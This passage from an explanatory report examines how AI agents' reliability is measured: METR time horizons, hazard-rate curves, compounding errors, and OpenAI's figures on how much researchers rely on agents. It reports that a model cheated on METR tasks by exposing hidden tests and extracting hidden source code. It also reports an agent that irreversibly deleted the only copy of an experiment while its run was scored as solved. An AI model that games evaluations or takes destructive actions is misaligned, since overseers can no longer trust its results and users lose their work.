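If an agent leaves out something that METR's scoring requires, it fails the run because no developer is there to add it. These failures, which a developer would otherwise have repaired, lower its success rate.

The table below shows how differently the two measures can behave. It combines GPT-5's curve with the 60-minute example, in which drafting and checking take 15 minutes and the person redoes any failed task by hand. Each row's horizon is four times the previous row's, while b stays at 0.81.

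| 50% time horizon | Success rate on one-hour tasks | Speed-up with a person checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 hours | 66% | 1.7 |
| 9.1 hours | 86% | 2.6 |
| 37 hours | 95% | 3.3 |
| 146 hours | 98% | 3.7 |

Between the last two rows, the failure rate on one-hour tasks falls by two thirds, from 5.1% to 1.7%, but the speed-up rises by only an eighth. A forecaster who measured only speed-ups on these tasks would think progress had nearly stopped. If the developer started giving the agent longer tasks, the speed-up might rise more, but the forecaster would then also need to know how the mix of tasks had changed.

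A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent can safely work without someone checking its output, because a failed run in METR's tests harms nobody and a firm's own tasks may be very different from METR's.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

METR uses human time to measure task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work before it needs a person. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. An agent could also run all day on a task and fail. METR doesn't report agents' own times because they vary so much with the provider and the scaffold.

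A two-hour horizon measures performance on METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and are self-contained, with clear instructions. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. If a developer with ten years on the same code gives an agent work that would take the developer two hours, the task may therefore be well beyond the agent's two-hour horizon.

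METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For a task to count as long, its parts must depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because many people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

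An agent with a 50% success rate may also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could identify the reliable third in advance might let GPT-5 do those tasks without review, even though it succeeded only about half the time on tasks of that length. METR identified them by running each task six times and scoring the results, but a firm has no such scores for a new task.

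The usual time horizons are also set at success rates far below 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### The trend since 2019

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a person needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. Agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. They could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job, but the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

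In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table shows some of the results and a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
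| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's old tasks. The same model's horizon rose by 55% mainly because METR changed the test, although some of the difference is random variation between runs.

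The estimated pace depends on where the trend starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to grow from 5 hours to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

A task of 160 hours is about a month of full-time work. Extending the trend since 2019 to predict when agents will reach that length gives a wait more than twice as long as extending the trend since 2024. The recent models are probably a better guide to current training methods, but there are fewer of them, so one unusual model affects the trend more. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old task set and about a fifth shorter on the new one, because older models scored lower on the new set and newer ones higher. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly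 different range of difficulty.

Forecasts based on the slower trend soon looked too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster pace and forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, a month after its release, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. That measurement alone was weak evidence of a jump, because the lower end of its uncertainty interval matched Opus 4.5's central estimate.

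### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

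If an agent completes almost every task, evaluators have to extend the fitted curve past the longest tasks to find the 50% point, and a few results can move that point a long way. When METR published a figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecaster can't tell much from the difference between two models' horizons above that level.

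Cheating added another problem in June, when METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard scaffold. In one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have completed honestly. Either way, an agent's cheating is a reason to keep checking its work, even if it could have done the tasks without cheating.

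### How well the numbers survive reanalysis

METR's calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although it may come from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how uncertainty in these times affects the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable.

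METR calculates human task times by averaging only successful attempts. If one person gives up after six hours on a task that a colleague finished in four, only the four hours count, which makes the task look easier than it was. Counting failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, METR also thinks its times are probably longer than a professional with the usual background knowledge would need, which would inflate the horizons.

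The people METR timed could also have been consistently faster or slower than typical experts. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours could then be anywhere from 2.3 to about 12 hours. But the error would multiply every agent's horizon by the same factor, so the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. If horizons double every 131 days, the error would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about five months. Over several years, using the wrong doubling time could easily shift that date more.

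METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an error that might change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler could not test for. Suppose these people's speed made 16-hour tasks look like eight-hour ones, while the times for half-hour tasks were right. An agent whose horizon seemed to grow from half an hour to eight hours (four doublings) would really have reached 16 hours (five doublings). The true doubling time would then be a fifth shorter than the measured one.

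Even correct human times may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each AI's ability and each task's difficulty, and a spline, a flexible curve, to relate difficulty to human time. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is not much harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in line with the logarithm of time. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

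From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about four times, and three of those doublings took place below 30 minutes. Part of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 may therefore have required less improvement than it appears to on the chart. The later growth can't be explained in the same way, because all of it was above the flat region. METR's estimate rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in nine months, a doubling time of under four months.

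ErnestScribbler's finding is compatible with this one, because the doubling time can be measured correctly even if some doublings are harder than others. But a forecaster who extends the trend also assumes that the next doublings will be about as hard as the recent ones, and neither analysis can confirm that for tasks longer than those in the test. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading each horizon alongside plots of how well human time tracks difficulty, especially as new tests include longer tasks. Their estimates predicted results held out from the fitting more accurately than METR's method did.

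### The November 2026 update and tasks that need judgment

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new evidence on the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but agents did less well when the work depended on judgment.

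One of these tasks was to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the results, and were well placed to do so because the task is close to their own work. Newsroom America reports that they did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar was lower than being useful to METR. Either way, the models reportedly improved within a year, but the lack of a useful evaluation is a reason not to hand the whole job to an agent yet.

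In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are hard to measure and to train for. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success, works best when a computer can easily check the result. Tests can check code, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that work whose answers are harder to check might not have sped up as much.

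METR had seen similar weaknesses in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities with the tasks it had. Yet the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. A supervisor might correct a poor measure in one sentence, but without that correction the agent could spend the rest of the project optimising the wrong thing.

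METR also relies less on the time horizon alone than it once did. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research report and a test of conceptual argument. This evidence is broader than a single number, but much of it comes from the model's developer.

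METR (2026) found that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, and based this largely on a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

Agents' judgment may lag behind their performance on verifiable tasks, in which case they will eventually do the open-ended work too. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar supports this interpretation. But judgment could also improve at a slower rate, so that the gap widens as horizons on verifiable tasks grow. Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to show which is happening. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

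## How failure rates add up over long tasks

METR's tests show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong. If a task has n steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each one right with probability p whatever happened before, then

chance of finishing correctly = p^n

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to move its customer accounts to a new database in 50 steps, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. Working alone, it completes the whole move correctly 36% of the time. If a developer catches and repairs nine errors in ten as they happen, only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and the success rate rises to about 90%. A manager who had only seen the agent working with the developer could reasonably call it dependable, even though it would fail almost two times in three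 on its own.

The developer's help can also hide progress. Suppose each step takes two minutes by hand, so the whole job takes 100 minutes. With the agent, the developer spends half a minute checking each step and two minutes repairing each error they catch.

| Success per step | Finishes 50 steps alone | Finishes with the developer | Steps at which success alone falls to 50% | Speed-up with the developer |
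|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 90% | 34 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 61% | 95% | 69 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.5% | 693 | 4.0 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99.95% | 6,931 | 4.0 |

When an agent's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task it can finish alone half the time grows tenfold, but the speed-up it gives a person it assists grows by only about 3%. If each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as in Karpathy's "march of nines", that work multiplies the task length by ten again and barely changes the speed-up.

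In general, an agent with success rate p per step can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the paper that gives this formula, argues that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because a model that goes from 99% to 99.5% per step scores barely higher on the test but can handle tasks twice as long. Task length keeps doubling as long as the error rate per step keeps halving.

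### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in minutes of human time instead. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an agent fails in the next unit of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

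Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents. It matched them about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard would then give an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

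People fit the constant-hazard pattern less well than AI models did. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would mean a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, though Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability could produce the same result.

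Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is only about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so the two are roughly six doublings apart. Ord calculated that, if horizons double every seven months, an agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after it reached 50%. At the 131-day doubling time that METR has measured since 2023, it would take a little over two years.

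### A curve with falling risk

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when risk changes over time. The chance of succeeding at a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k sets the shape. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when it is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The natural reading was that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, and that this effect is stronger in people.

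Ord accepted the finding within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" after all. For every model, k was significantly below 1, which is stronger evidence than the better fit alone, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k stayed near 0.6, so the shape of the curve hardly changed.

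Estimates at high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. The table shows three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The logistic curve is as steep as the one METR originally fitted to GPT-5.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Logistic | 1.8 hours | 2 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 30 seconds | 20% |

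For the two Weibull-type rows (a constant hazard is the case k = 1), the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/k). The expression in brackets is 0.0145, so a 50% horizon of 10 hours gives a 99% horizon of 8.7 minutes when k is 1, about 5 minutes when k is 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, and 31 seconds when k is 0.6. With the human value of 0.37, a person with the same 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of less than half a second. That result is implausible, which is a good reason to distrust all such extrapolations.

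### Why the data cannot choose a curve

The logistic and Weibull curves are nearly the same where METR has most of its information. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, though the logistic fitted slightly better overall. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he considered it more plausible in advance, but noted that it gives a 99% horizon about one twentieth as long as the logistic does from the same data. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

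More tests would help only if there were very many. For the agent with a 10-hour horizon, the three curves predict failure on about 1%, 3% and 5% of nine-minute tasks. Telling 3% from 5% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 600 separate nine-minute tasks, while METR's whole set has 228 tasks of all lengths. At failure rates around 0.01%, Hamilton estimates that more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks would be needed. Running the same few tasks thousands of times would not replace separate tasks, because the runs would share whatever makes those few easy or hard.

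The 80% horizon is less independent of the 50% horizon than it looks. A reply to Moss in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) points out that METR reads both off the same logistic curve. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Moss changed the 80% horizon about tenfold by allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The 50% horizon is steadier, though METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that correcting the fitting procedure lowered it by up to 20% for recent models.

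A firm that wants an agent to work unsupervised at 99% reliability can't work out a safe task length from the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The firm has to test the agent on many tasks of the length it plans to assign.

### Does risk really fall during a task?

Hamilton's curve compares short tasks with long ones rather than following an agent through a single task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant risk look like a falling one, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote.

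Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks (the hard ones) and 16 hours on the rest (the easy ones), and that its chance of failing in any given hour stays constant within each task. It will succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, its successes at longer lengths are almost all on easy ones. This makes the risk appear to fall over the course of a typical task, from 27% in the first hour to about 6% an hour after the fourth, even though it is constant within every task.

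Zhao proves that this problem is general. If the measured k is 0.6, the true value within each task could be 0.6 or anything higher, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty between tasks, and the usual fit returned a k of 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and the hazard were constant, requiring an agent to succeed four times in a row would be like giving it a task four times as long, so its 50% horizon would fall to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon fell by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome for 83% of the combinations of task and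 AI, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Zhao used this agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, and found no sign that it falls. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. The newer data were less clear, and the result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

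These estimates also assume that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next step. Each of 100 chains came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. These results are equivalent to average error rates of about 0.6% and 1.4% per step. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop in accuracy between 48 and 96 steps.

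Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The success rate per step, p in p^n, can therefore fall as n rises, so a rate measured on short tasks may be too optimistic for long ones. The evidence comes from two fairly small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for a leading agent writing software.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway value, and its error rate returned to that of a short task. A developer who confirms an intermediate result and starts the agent afresh from there may have a similar effect. This would make the agent look better at long tasks than it is, even if the developer never corrects an error.

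### Building on mistakes

The formula p^n also assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required little planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word at a time, and asked for a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but by step 15 even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

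Part of the decline came from the models' own errors. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at step 100, even if it was large enough to stay accurate with a long, error-free record. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate after a record full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Reasoning also let models do much longer tasks in one go. At a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.8%, a difference that would be hard to see in a test of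 single steps.

Later work on more realistic tasks suggests that reasoning models can still base later steps on earlier mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, using models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and other families. People labelled the first mistake in each run and, for software engineering and computer use, every step.

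| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Tasks solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

Some of the jump in errors after a wrong step may come from differences between tasks, since an agent makes more mistakes of every kind on a hard task. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves. Rahman and colleagues traced the content of the mistakes and judged many of the later ones to be consequences of earlier ones. Invalid commands, for example, were common but usually followed from a false belief the agent had formed several steps before.

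### Noticing and repairing errors

The last row of the table shows how much recovery matters. Software runs averaged 28 steps. With a 3.0% chance of a first mistake at each step, about 43% of runs of that length would contain no mistake, and if every mistake were fatal, 43% would be the success rate. Solving 72% of the remaining tasks anyway would raise it to about 84%. In computer use, with 33 steps and a 5.3% chance of a first mistake at each, the same calculation gives a rise from 17% to only 32%. (Both totals are rough, because some runs fail without any single decisive mistake.)

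Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software agent that overlooks its error may still see a failing test or an error message, and a passing test later confirms the fix. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but had less evidence of whether a fix had worked. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven.

Other studies from 2026 also found that agents can recover from errors. In a survival game, *ASIWorld* (2026) found that nearly all agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, but did worse when no error signal prompted them to act. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 command-line tasks and found that in 39% to 44% of them the agent had noticed and fixed an error it had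 made. A model in which any error ends the task would be far too pessimistic for this kind of work.

Errors of judgment are harder to repair because they seldom produce an error message. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied office-style workflows of more than 60 steps across several applications. High-level mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step. Starting from a clean state, GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the workflows and the open model OpenCUA-72B completed 5%. But even the best models noticed an existing error without a hint in at most 38% of cases, and they left more than 76% of failures unrepaired.

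A strong model may have a low repair rate because the errors it still makes are the hardest ones, not because it is bad at correcting itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which a model with 66% accuracy corrected 27% of its own errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected only 17%. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, the weaker model would still be wrong about 25% of the time after correction, and the stronger one about 5%.

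Uplift is also a much better indicator of an agent's reliability when errors are discovered late and are laborious to undo than when repairs are quick. In the 50-step example, the developer repaired each error immediately, in two minutes. If the developer instead notices the error 17 steps later and has to redo everything since then by hand, each repair takes about 36 minutes. The speed-up then drops from 3.7 to 1.7 at 98% reliability per step, but is still 3.8 at 99.9%.

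Some errors can't be repaired. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. A check of the final result would miss this kind of damage. A supervisor has to stop irreversible actions before they take effect, because the agent can't undo them later.

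### Voting and a million steps without an error

Running several copies of a model and taking a majority vote is another way to avoid errors. If each copy is wrong on 1% of steps and their errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong on about 0.03%. The task length at which the chance of success falls to 50% then rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. Voting doesn't correct errors that all three copies share, such as misreading the instructions in the same way.

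*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how far error correction can go in favourable conditions. The task was a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves. The system split it into single moves, drew several answers for each and accepted one only when it had enough votes. A 50% chance of finishing without an error required an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves, and single answers were much less reliable than that. A few moves took many more rounds of voting than the rest, but the errors varied enough between answers that voting eventually picked the right move every time.

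Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete in their addition task. They held the vote after each copy of the model had carried out many steps and had many chances to go wrong. The puzzle system voted after every move, before an error could affect the next one. It could do this because the puzzle divides into a million small moves that all follow the same rule. Moving the shop's accounts to a new database isn't already divided into steps like these, and an agent can make mistakes in deciding how to divide it.

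An automatic checker can help where voting can't. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in an agent's record, then used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software fixes and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. Using Scout eliminated nearly half the failures on the command-line tasks without human help, but most failures remained on the other two sets.

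### Whether an agent fails predictably

When an agent does some tasks reliably and fails others, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, a firm can leave the reliable work unchecked only if it can tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how predictably agents behave, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the tools and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service tasks and hardly at all on more open-ended general-assistant tasks.

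Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent could halve its failure rate without raising its reliability score. Their consistency measure gives a 1 both to a task that an agent solves in all five runs and to one that it fails in all five, but only 0.04 to a task that it solves in three of the five. The flat reliability score therefore means that the agents' remaining failures have become little easier to anticipate, not that the agents fail as often as they used to.

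Agents' stated confidence did come closer to their average success rate, which helps a firm estimate how many failures to expect. But to decide which work to check, the firm needs the agent to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. On the open-ended tasks, agents had not noticeably improved at this, and some of the newest models were worse at it. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that a 90% success rate can be good enough when a person reviews the work, but not when the agent works alone and nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

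## How often agents at work still need a person

Benchmarks measure how much agents finish alone on tasks that researchers prepared. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how much of their own staff's work agents finish alone. OpenAI's figures are especially useful because they also show how heavily the same staff rely on agents. OpenAI researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the share of tasks the agents complete without help.

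### More agent hours than human hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day people worked. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

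Even if the researchers had supervised all day, they would have had only about 19 minutes for each hour an agent ran. That is still enough time for a lot of correction, and far more than the maximum of four and a half minutes per driving hour that Waymo's remote assistants could provide. Running time is also a poor measure of output, since an agent can spend an afternoon on an approach that a researcher then discards. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

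Fortune (2026) reports that a few people run many agents at once, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. In mid-August the median researcher's daily agent use was worth more than $600 at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile was worth more than $7,000. By October the median had risen to $2,400. This is roughly the pace Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, although a switch to more expensive models may explain some of the rise.

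In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) included a survey of how much researchers value the agents. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents multiply output by about 1.7, because 60% of the staff with agents would match the full staff without them. The question was hypothetical, and METR's 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Still, the size of the trade suggests that researchers find the agents more than slightly useful.

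### What the agents finished alone

The November report also estimates how often agents completed a task with no human intervention. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate for the shorter tasks took seven months to double, while the median researcher's spending on agents quadrupled in about two months. Even in October, agents failed or had help on more than half of the shorter tasks and about two thirds of the longer ones.

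Many of the tasks that had help succeeded. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks without one, then more than 70% succeeded in total. A manager who counted finished work would see an agent that succeeds at least twice as often as it does alone. (The calculation is rough, since the two reports cover different periods and use different methods.)

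These percentages are close to the unassisted success rate, but they don't measure unsupervised operation, because a researcher who lets an agent finish without interrupting may still read the result carefully before using it. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary. For example, a researcher might have changed their mind about what they wanted, or answered a question the agent could have settled by looking at the code.

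### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI could not have people review every session, so it used an agentic classifier, an AI system that goes through the records and judges how each task turned out. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks for which the classifier found evidence of the outcome, and excluded those the classifier marked as uncertain.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured rate a lot. Suppose the classifier cannot label a quarter of the tasks, and labels 46% of the rest as completed without help. The rate for all tasks could then be anywhere from about 35%, if agents completed none of the uncertain tasks without help, to about 60%, if they completed all of them. The omitted tasks are also unlikely to be typical. Checking whether a program ran is easier than checking whether an analysis was sound, so the labeled tasks probably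 include a larger share of the work agents do well.

OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison. The March and October figures can be compared with each other, but not safely with the graphs in the September report.

Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

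These two rates could still speed up a researcher's work by about the same amount. In the 60-minute example, a 79% success rate gives a speed-up of 2.2 if the person has to redo failures by hand, and a 25% rate gives a speed-up of 2.0 if each failure takes only 20 minutes to repair.

The agents also did little of the planning. OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Measuring the amount of text may understate the agents' part in planning, because choosing between ten experiments can take one sentence while coding the chosen one can take thousands of lines. However, OpenAI separately states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results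 to pursue.

Agents seem to have replaced people most completely in troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended its office hours. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved. A researcher with a broken experiment can usually tell at once whether the agent's fix worked.

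### Whether the agents or the tasks changed

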